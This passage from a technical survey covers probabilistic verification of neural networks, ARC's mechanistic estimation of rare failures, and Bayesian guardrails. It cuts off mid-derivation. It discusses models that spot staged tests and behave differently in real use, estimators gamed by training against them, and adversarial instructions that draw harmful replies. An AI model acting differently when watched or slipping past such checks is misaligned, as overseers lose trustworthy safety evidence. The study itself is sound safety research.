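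PV also needs the exact probability of each box. This is easy to compute for independent inputs and for Bayesian networks. For correlated Gaussian inputs, PV starts from independent Gaussians and adds a linear layer in front of the network to correlate them.

Bounds on several probabilities can show whether a network satisfies a fairness rule. A common rule requires a disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times that of the advantaged group. If the disadvantaged group's rate is between 30% and 34% and the advantaged group's is between 36% and 40%, the ratio is between 0.75 and 0.94, which is inconclusive. Tightening the bounds to 32–33% and 38–39% raises the lower limit on the ratio to 0.82, which proves that the network satisfies the rule.

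The standard test for such programs is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between crewless aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Boetius and colleagues bounded how often three of them break a rule about the advice "clear of conflict" when inputs are uniformly distributed. They used an older desktop computer without a graphics processor. An exact method, ProVe_SLR, had taken hours on stronger hardware:

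| Network | Exact failure rate | Time for exact rate | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| 4-9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| 5-8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% |

They also ran ε-ProVe, which computes an upper bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. PV's upper bound is certain to hold, and in 13 of 36 cases it was also tighter and took less time to compute.

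Plain sampling is harder to beat. A computer can run a network of this size on a million random inputs in seconds. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the failure rate to within 0.33 percentage points, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. This interval is about as wide as the one PV computes for network 4-3 in an hour.

### Why more inputs cost so much

As with GuBPI, cutting the range of each of d inputs into k equal parts makes k^d boxes. The boundary between safe and failing inputs is a surface with d − 1 dimensions, so it usually passes through about k^(d−1) boxes. These boxes stay undecided and together hold about 1/k of the probability. Narrowing the gap between the upper and lower bounds to 0.01 therefore requires k to be about 100. That leaves about one undecided box for one input, 100 for two, 10⁸ for five and 10¹⁶ for nine. Clever splitting avoids small boxes away from the boundary,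 but it still needs them along the boundary unless the boundary runs parallel to the boxes' sides.

Boetius and colleagues tested this growth with networks of ten neurons that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The inputs are all discrete, with 38,000 combinations for four inputs and 2.4 billion for eight. PV checked the fairness rule in under 30 minutes for up to seven inputs but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight.

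Network size mattered much less. With four inputs, the running time barely changed between 10 and 10,000 neurons. However, the larger networks predicted no better than the small ones, so their boundaries may have been just as simple. Networks that need many neurons to predict well could be much harder to verify.

For images, splitting the inputs is hopeless. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels just once makes 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

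### Splitting on neurons

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the signs of neurons' inputs. In the one-neuron example, if 2x − 1 is negative, f is 0 and never fails. Otherwise f equals 2x − 1 and fails only when that exceeds 0.4, which has probability 0.3. This single split gives the exact failure probability, while splitting the range of x only approaches it.

In a larger network, a branch is a list of neurons with a fixed sign for each one. Linear bound propagation bounds the output and the listed neurons above and below by linear functions. To get a lower bound on the probability that the network obeys the rule in this branch, BaB-prob replaces every condition with a stricter linear one, so that any input meeting the stricter conditions also meets the real ones. Looser linear conditions give the upper bound.

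BaB-prob adds up these bounds over all branches. The totals are valid because every input belongs to exactly one branch. If they do not settle whether the network obeys the rule with the required probability, BaB-prob splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds, using another neuron. The procedure must end because a network has finitely many neurons and the bounds are exact once every neuron's sign is known. In the worst case, though, the number of branches doubles with each neuron.

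Wang and Tsiotras took correctly classified images, added weak Gaussian noise, and asked whether the network would score the correct label above one randomly chosen wrong label with a probability of at least 95%. They ran similar tests on networks from a verification competition. The table shows the share of problems that each program solved within two minutes. For BaB-prob, it gives the result from the better of its two rules for choosing neurons. PROVEN is an older method that computes linear bounds once and never splits.

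| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 photos, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

PV did better on the two sets with four or five inputs, but BaB-prob did better on another set with two to five inputs. On the deepest digit network, PV solved no more problems than PROVEN, so splitting the inputs apparently didn't help there. BaB-prob can handle more than 10,000 neurons because the noise is so weak that most of them probably never change sign. In the digit tests, the whole noise vector was shorter than 0.02 in 99.7% of cases. A question about all possible images would leave the signs of far more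 neurons undecided.

BaB-prob's proof assumes exact probabilities for the linear conditions, but these are slow to compute for Gaussian noise in hundreds of dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each one from 100,000 random samples in their experiments. More than 99.5% of the resulting certificates had a stated confidence above 99.99%, but none is a sound bound. The stated confidence is itself approximate because it is calculated from estimates where the formula requires true values. The formula also assumes a single check, but the program checks repeatedly and stops when a check succeeds.

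Sampling the network directly gives the same kind of guarantee with much less effort. If the network correctly labels at least 95.7% of 100,000 noisy copies of an image, Hoeffding's inequality proves the 95% claim with 99.99% confidence. This takes about a second on a modern graphics processor, even for the largest digit network. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to obtain the correct answers for their smallest test networks. BaB-prob will be more useful if it can compute its probabilities exactly, or at least bound them.

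### Letting samples choose the cuts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, returned to splitting the inputs but used samples to decide where to cut. Their program takes the most probable undecided box, runs the network on random points inside it, and favors points whose outputs are close to the failure threshold. It then fits a regression tree, which makes a series of cuts to group points with similar outputs. Each group occupies a smaller box, and CROWN checks whether the network always fails or never fails on inputs in that box. Li and colleagues call the decided boxes probabilistic hulls.

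In the one-neuron example, we might use the samples to choose cuts at 0.69 and 0.705. CROWN then proves that f never fails below 0.69 and always fails above 0.705, so the probability of failure is between 0.295 and 0.31. Cuts at 0.5 and 0.75 gave looser bounds of 0.25 and 0.5.

The samples determine where the program cuts, but a box counts only if CROWN proves its verdict, so unlucky samples make the bounds wider but still sound. The inputs are Gaussian and therefore unbounded, and any probability outside the starting box remains undecided.

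Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. Their program took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes, and left gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. ProbStar, which follows sets of inputs through the network, was slower on every network and left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points, but its lower bound on the failure probability was higher for eight of the nine. Basic branch and bound took more than two hours on every network, but this version always cut the longest side, which is not the rule that works best for PV.

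A gap of several percentage points is large when failures are rare. For network 2-2, the lower and upper bounds on the failure probability were 0.8% and 7.6%, which differ by a factor of nine.

The other test used a network with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons that controls a simulated rocket landing. The program finished each of four problems in 13 to 34 seconds, compared with about two to four minutes for ProbStar. Its gaps were always smaller than ProbStar's, but they still ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points, and we can learn very little about whether the rocket is safe from a 65-point gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case.

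### When the weights are uncertain

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights follow a probability distribution that represents uncertainty about their correct values after training. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Matthew Wicker and colleagues computed a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from this distribution obeys a rule for every input in a given region. Their method takes a box of weights and propagates intervals for both the inputs and the weights through the network. If the resulting bounds show that the output obeys the rule for the whole box, the probability of the box counts toward the lower bound.

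Suppose the network ReLU(wx) has a Gaussian weight w with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the input x can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, and the output must not exceed 1.4. If w is between 0.8 and 1.2, the output is at most 1.2 · 1.1 = 1.32, so the network is safe. The weight falls in this range with probability 95.4%, so the probability that the network is safe is at least 95.4%.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also uses boxes of unsafe weights to get an upper bound on the share of networks that are safe. In this example, any weight above 1.3 breaks the rule at x = 1.1. Such weights have a probability of 0.13%, so at most 99.87% of the networks are safe, compared with the true figure of 99.7%.

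The number of weights makes this difficult. A network the size of an ACAS Xu network has five inputs but about 13,300 weights and biases. If these are independent and Gaussian, a box that extends two standard deviations either way in each weight holds only about 10⁻²⁶⁹ of the probability. To hold half of it, the box must extend about four standard deviations either way, which makes the bounds much looser. One could also draw weights at random and run an ordinary verifier on each draw, which gives a statistical guarantee. With either method, the weight distribution usually only approximates the true posterior, and the bounds do not cover that error.

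### When the output is random

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so it has a failure probability even on a single input. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds this probability by branching over replies. Each run of the model gives the exact probabilities of all possible next tokens. BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished reply and checks finished ones automatically.

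Suppose a model starts its reply with "No" with probability 0.7 and then stops with probability 0.9, and starts with "Yes" with probability 0.2 and then stops with probability 0.5. If the complete reply "No" is acceptable and "Yes" is not, we can prove with three runs of the model that the probability of an unacceptable reply is at least 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1 and at most 1 − 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.37. BEAVER needs no bounds on the network's internal values, so the network's size affects only the time per run.

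Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for toxic text, insecure code and leaks of private data. They call a prompt risky if the probability of an unacceptable reply exceeds a chosen limit. With the same budget, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier did.

Proving a prompt safe is much harder than proving it risky. If the limit is 0.1%, unacceptable replies with a total probability above 0.1% are enough to prove risk, but a proof of safety needs acceptable replies that total at least 99.9%. Long replies make a safety proof infeasible. If a model chooses evenly between two words at each of 100 steps, every reply has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and no practical search can cover a noticeable share of them. BEAVER's search order is provably the best way to resolve all replies above a given probability, but the many less probable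 replies can still make up most of the total probability. The bounds also depend on the checker, which may be wrong about what is harmful.

These bounds apply to one prompt at a time. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled adversarial instructions from a distribution, placed them around a request, and computed a confidence interval for the fraction that were risky. For every model and task they tested, at least 42% of the instructions in the distribution were risky, with 95% confidence.

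### Testing on samples

The statistical alternative is forward sampling, which means drawing inputs from the distribution, counting the failures and reporting a confidence limit. It works for a network of any size.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach for networks with memory, whose behavior depends on a history of inputs. A classifier first checks which histories are valid, so the final error includes both the classifier's error and the sampling error. About 20,700 queries are enough to estimate the rate of undesired behavior to within 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. This is too imprecise to show that failures are rare, because the upper limit on the rate can't be lower than 5%.

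When tests produce no failures, the 3/n rule gives a better limit, but safety-critical systems need very low limits. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes more than 340,000 years of failure-free flight. A sound method can sometimes prove that a network never fails, which no number of samples can do. In the one-neuron example, a single box would prove this if failure meant an output above 1.1.

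He and colleagues nevertheless argue that probabilistic limits are the right goal for embodied AI, which controls machines such as cars and robots. Proving such a system safe in every situation is infeasible because verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the model, and current methods support only some types of network. Simplifying the problem often makes the results so cautious that the system becomes unusable. Society already accepts some remaining risk from cars and aircraft, so He and colleagues propose proving that the risk is below a threshold and then gradually lowering it.

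Their plan is to use formal methods to prove safety in as many situations as possible, and sampling to cover the rest. If the verified situations make up 99% of the total and the overall failure rate must be below one in a million, the rate in the remaining 1% only has to be below one in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 failure-free tests instead of three million.

To reduce the number of tests further, they suggest importance sampling with a proposal distribution that favors dangerous situations. Another option is extreme value theory, which estimates the probability of a crash from how close other encounters came to one. He and colleagues note that the theory's assumptions may not hold in practice.

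Boetius et al. take the opposite view for high-risk uses and prefer bounds that are certain to hold. The chance of sampling error is a weak argument for this, since a few more samples make it negligible. A stronger argument concerns the distribution of the inputs. He et al. list three errors that a statistical proof has to account for, and more samples reduce only the first: the sample is finite, the simulated situations may not occur as often as real ones, and the system may behave differently in reality than in simulation.

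The difference between simulated and real situations matters especially when the threshold is low. Even if the two distributions are within a total variation distance of 0.001, which would be an excellent match, the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one by 0.001, a thousand times the one-in-a-million threshold. No realistic amount of data could show that a traffic model is accurate enough to rule this out.

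The bounds that branch and bound gives on the failure probability also depend on the assumed input distribution, but what it proves about each box does not. In the one-neuron example, f never fails for x below 0.625, however often such inputs occur. If the distribution changes, we can compute new bounds from the new probabilities of the same boxes without running the network again. Even an adversary who chooses the inputs cannot cause a failure inside a safe box. Successful tests, by contrast, cannot rule out failures at nearby untested inputs.

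## The Alignment Research Center: predicting a network's average output from its weights

Sound bounds on a failure probability become impractical when a network has many inputs, and sampling reveals little about very rare failures. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, is developing mechanistic estimates, which predict a network's average output from its weights alone. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this average is the failure probability. The estimates can be wrong, and so far the center's main theorem shows only that their error is small on average over networks with random weights.

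### What sampling cannot find

A million random tests will usually miss a failure that occurs on one input in 100 million. More tests would help, unless the model recognizes them as tests. The Alignment Research Center explained in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that a highly intelligent system may not fall for "honey pots," staged situations that tempt it to misbehave.

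If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, even a billion tests would only give a precise estimate of its behavior in tests. Computing an estimate from the weights involves no test for the model to detect, but it still requires a description of the inputs the model will receive in real use.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions all hold, and the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, all three hold with probability (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one such case, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities. Three million samples cannot confirm that the conditions are independent, so this has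 to be established from the structure. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the center hopes to use such estimates. Software would monitor training, detect structure as it appears in the weights, and pass it to the estimator as advice. The estimator would then compute the probability of catastrophic behavior, and further training would reduce that estimate, all without an example of such behavior.

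### The matching sampling principle

The center's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. In its first version, this matching sampling principle says that every network architecture has an estimator that takes the weights, a short explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε, and meets three requirements:

- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
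- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² samples.
- It is mechanistic.

The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and no human needs to understand it.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but roughly it means that the estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, everything known about its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, counting only the inputs it had checked. If the network outputs 1 for every input, there should be a short explanation of why, and the estimator may return 1 only if it is given that explanation.

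This first version is flawed because the explanation could simply contain the answer. The center therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over random contexts, since a short explanation cannot list the answers for all of them.

The argument for the principle is informal. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits seems likely to output 1 half the time, but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be a coincidence, some structure in the circuit must cause it. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, and an explanation can describe the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. These examples make the principle plausible, but they do not rule out a circuit whose structure has no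 short explanation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the general conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The conjecture would imply, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A stronger version of the principle therefore adds a second algorithm that follows the training process and builds the explanation in about the same time as training. If that worked, training and explaining a network would together take roughly twice as much computation as training alone.

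### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues proved a case of the principle for random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The network's inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Their method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the neurons' joint distribution from one layer to the next.

It starts from a formula for a single neuron. If z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

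average of ReLU(z) = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the average is 0.399. A similar formula gives a variance of 0.341.

In the first layer, every neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, which is also Gaussian, so the formula is exact. Later layers are harder because they combine neurons that depend on the same inputs. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a third computes ReLU of their difference. One of the first two is always 0, so their product is 0 and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 · 0.159 = 1, which is correct because the difference is x. The third neuron's average is again 0.399, whereas ignoring the covariance would give 0.329. Covariances therefore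 capture some of the dependence between repeated values that interval arithmetic ignores.

Means and covariances are not always enough to estimate the average output accurately. If the third neuron instead adds the first two and subtracts 1, it computes ReLU(|x| − 1). The sum |x| has mean 0.798 and variance 0.363, but it is never negative and has a long tail on one side, so it is not Gaussian. Treating it as Gaussian gives an average of 0.153, but the true value is 0.167. Correcting for the skew of |x| raises the estimate to 0.165.

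That correction uses the third cumulant. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants describe the skewness of single variables and its equivalent for groups of three. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

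For a whole network, the method works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. Compute the cumulants of each weighted sum. This step is exact and applies the weights once to the means, twice to the covariances and three times to the third-order cumulants.
3. Compute the cumulants after the ReLU. An infinite series expresses them in terms of the cumulants before it, and the algorithm keeps only the most important terms.
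4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then return the mean of the output.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls algorithms of this type deduction–projection estimators. A deduction step does part of the computation exactly, and a projection step simplifies the result before it grows too large. Step 3 of cumulant propagation involves some deduction and some projection.

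The choice of terms is delicate. For two standard Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, the covariance after ReLU is

0.25ρ + 0.0796ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴ + …

In a random network of width 256, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically on the order of 1/16, which makes the second term about 50 times smaller than the first. But for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, ρ is 1, and stopping after two terms gives 0.330 instead of 0.341 at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore handle such repeated neurons separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error no longer shrank as networks got wider.

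### The theorem and the experiments

A layer of n neurons has about n^K cumulants of order K. For n = 256, there are 65,536 of second order, 17 million of third order and 4.3 billion of fourth order. Tracking cumulants up to order K reduces the mean squared error to a level roughly proportional to 1/n^K. When K is 3 or more, storing them more compactly reduces the computation by a factor of about n.

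To reach a mean squared error on the order of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each of 1/ε² samples passes through n² weights per layer. The theorem says that cumulant propagation needs only n/ε². For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that is 10⁹ instead of 10¹², before constant factors. The conditions are restrictive:

- The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 2/n.
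- The depth stays fixed while the width grows without limit.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not, though Wu and colleagues expect that the proof can cover it with more work.
- ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The theorem doesn't specify its constants, which depend on depth, so it gives no numerical error for any particular width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error scales as (L/n)^K for L hidden layers.

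The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion samples per network to determine the correct answers. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the algorithm fell behind sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The algorithm's running time was often longer than sampling's, which the paper attributes to unoptimized code.

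The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a small probability. Sampling with 5,695 runs does worse than always answering zero once that probability falls below 1/5,695. For a similar amount of computation, third-order cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, about two in a million. Sampling would need more than six million runs to match that. However, these rare events favor cumulant propagation because the input to the threshold in a wide random network is close to Gaussian, which makes its tail easy to extrapolate.

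The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so they can also guide training. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without using any samples. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### An average over networks

The guarantee is much weaker than a sound bound. In the example above, the Gaussian approximation to |x| gives a 9% probability to negative values, which interval arithmetic rules out because neither ReLU can be negative. Cumulant propagation returns an estimate without error bounds, so its output doesn't show how large the error is for a particular network.

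An average-case guarantee limits how many networks can have large errors. If the mean squared error over random networks is 10⁻⁶, at most 1% of them can have an error above 0.01, since otherwise the average would be higher. This resembles an (ε, δ) guarantee with δ = 0.01, but the probability is over the choice of network. Unlike with ApproxMC, repeating the program doesn't make failure less likely, because cumulant propagation gives the same error every time it runs on the same network.

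The center has similar average-case results outside neural networks, for averages of long products with random factors. One such average is the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula. Each clause has the value 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, and the share is the product of these values, averaged over all assignments. The three-clause formula used earlier to show that exact inference is hard has 11 solutions among 16 assignments, a share of 0.69. Each clause holds for 7/8 of the assignments, so treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)³ ≈ 0.67. The two numbers differ because the clauses share variables.

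The center's estimator multiplies in one clause at a time. After each exact multiplication, it replaces the product with a simpler function that keeps the parts most likely to affect the average once the remaining clauses are multiplied in. This roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for random formulas with three variables per clause and for the volume of the overlap of random half-spaces. It does worse relative to sampling for the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones (a sum like the determinant, but without minus signs). None of these estimators replaces ApproxMC, which bounds the relative error for any formula.

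### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the center and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the problem to the public. Contestants submitted programs that receive the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of each neuron. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, a program's score is its mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget it uses. That fraction has a minimum, so inaccurate programs that use very little computation cannot win. AIcrowd counts arithmetic operations instead of time, so fast hardware gives no advantage. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, though the center strongly expected the best methods not to use it.

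The warm-up networks had 8 layers of 256 neurons. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers, as announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Phase 2 used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. In both phases the budget was enough to run a network about 65,000 times.

The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Several participants reported replacing random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread points. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reported that such a set scored 4.2 times better than plain Monte Carlo. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A technique census of Phase 1*, describes another contestant's proof that, for an idealized network of unlimited width, no fixed set of this size with positive weights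 on its points can do noticeably better.

Methods that used only the weights did much worse. Team Puffi entered both kinds. Their weight-based program, described in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶. Their other entry, described in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge: Phase 1, Two Final Submissions*, combined fixed points with an analytical correction and scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is 18 times better. The census also compares the weight-based program with a fixed set of points on 30 new networks. The program's error in layer 32 was 7.9 times that of the fixed points. Its error was still 77% lower than that of the center's third-order algorithm, so that algorithm's error must have been about 35 times that of the fixed points.

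The gap to plain sampling was smaller. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (2026), another participant's write-up, compares a weight-based method with Monte Carlo at matched computation. The table shows the ratio of their errors, so the weight-based method wins wherever the number is below 1:

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
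| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The Phase 1 networks, with 32 layers of width 256, are almost exactly at the point where the two methods tie. AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, which would make a third-order method's error about 500 times smaller if the conjecture about (L/n)^K is right.

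Participants' figures from Phase 2 show a clear reversal. *Everything we tried* (2026), by 504aldo, describes a third-order program that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in early September. It used a quarter of the budget and scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. The center's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so much of the work went into compressing it. Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

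One of the shortcuts halved the error by approximating part of the fourth-order cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, with a single factor per layer. 504aldo says that why it works is an open question. The accuracy of a program that uses such a shortcut has been measured on random networks, but the theorem of Wu and colleagues does not cover it.

It is less clear what won. According to the census, the two best Phase 1 scores disappeared from the public leaderboard in a final rescoring, and most contestants published nothing. One contestant counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented. Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the prizes depend on a re-run with new networks. A participant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners, but AIcrowd does not appear to have published final results for either phase by early December.

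### From random to trained networks

Random networks have no learned behavior, but the center compares its result for them to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, and the "inductive step" would update the estimate each time training changes the weights.

Cumulant propagation cannot do this on its own because it assumes that low-order cumulants matter most, and training can make specific high-order ones important. Suppose a neuron checks whether 20 random input bits match a password by computing ReLU(number of matches − 19). It outputs 1 if all 20 bits match and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A Gaussian approximation to the number of matches gives an average 15 times too high. With other structures the estimate could be too low, and a safety test would then pass a dangerous network.

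The proposed remedy is the advice that Winer describes, which would specify the high-order cumulants for the estimator to track. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. The center admits that this does not quite work as stated. If a network begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights, the structure that matters may be in the function's output, and a description of the weights would miss it.

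Results for trained networks are still modest. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the last set of weights is trained. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with at most 1,500 parameters each, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Of the three the center describes in detail, it fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

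The center had also studied rare outputs of trained language models before it adopted its current approach. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small transformers would produce a particular unlikely token on random inputs. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate its tail. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling depends on finding such inputs, which is hard if a model fails only in situations nobody has thought of.

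David Matolcsi, who worked at the center for more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became skeptical. He argues that explaining anything interesting requires solving "capacity allocation," the problem of deciding which parts of a network a limited explanation should describe in detail. He considers this extremely hard and thinks nobody knows how to do it. According to a later reply from the center's side, the new plan does not require solving this problem. It uses a family of estimators with different computing budgets, which need no explanation for random quantities and an explanation of the structure for structured ones. The results on random networks support the claim about random quantities. Matolcsi doubts the claim about structured quantities, which has not yet been demonstrated on a network of realistic size.

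Training a network to lower its estimated risk creates another difficulty. Suppose an estimator seriously underestimates the risk of 1% of networks. If we produce 1,000 networks and keep the one with the lowest estimated risk, we may well choose one of the roughly ten that it misjudges. Gradient descent searches far more thoroughly than that. Winer therefore says that the estimator must be adversarially robust, meaning that it stays accurate even under such training.

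The center responds that the explaining algorithm has access to the selection process and can include it in the explanation. If many networks were tried during training and an unusual one was kept, the explanation would record this. The estimator would have to rely on that record because it could not check it. The center considers this acceptable because it wants a guarantee that holds on average over the randomness of training, including the choices made during training.

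Even a reliable estimator would need a mathematical description of the inputs and outcomes. Cumulant propagation begins with a Gaussian formula for the inputs, but we have no such formula for the messages people send to ChatGPT, only a large collection of examples. Winer also lists the need for a precisely defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, are.

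## Bayesian guardrails: safety decisions that rest on computed probabilities

A Bayesian guardrail is a separate program that checks each action before an AI agent takes it. The program computes the probability that the action would cause harm in the current situation, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. Unlike the estimates in the last section, which average over all the inputs a network might receive, this probability is for a single action, so computing it requires no description of future inputs. It does require a posterior over theories of how the world works.

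In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a program can guarantee when several theories fit the data and nobody knows which is true. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom is right. Averaging the members' estimates of harm can fail if the right member is in the minority. Following the most pessimistic member is safe, but then one member with a far-fetched theory can block every action. Their bound weights each estimate by the posterior probability of its theory and adds a margin in case the evidence so far has been misleading.

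### Deriving the bound

Suppose we have a list of theories, possibly infinite, and theory i has prior P(i). Each theory assigns probabilities to the observations and to harm. One theory, i*, is true, and its prior is above zero. After observing data D, theory i has posterior P(i | D).

Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's posterior, so the proof first limits how far it can fall. For example, suppose the true theory has prior 0.1 and its only rival has prior 0.9. The true theory gives the next observation a probability of 0.5, and the rival gives it 0.9. If the observation occurs, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.05/0.86 ≈ 0.058. If it doesn't, the posterior rises to 0.05/0.14 ≈ 0.357. The reciprocals of these posteriors are 17.2 and 2.8. The true theory generates the data, so each case has probability 0.5 and the reciprocals average 10, the reciprocal of the prior.

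This is general. For any list of theories and any kind of observation, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, applies to positive quantities of this kind. It says that the probability of ever reaching 1/δ times the starting value is at most δ, however long the process runs. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

P(i* | D) ≥ δ · P(i*)

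The rest is algebra. Multiplying and dividing the true probability of harm by P(i* | D) gives

P(harm | i*) = P(i* | D) · P(harm | i*) / P(i* | D) ≤ P(i* | D) · P(harm | i*) / (δ · P(i*))

We don't know which theory is i*, so we replace the numerator by its largest value over the whole list:

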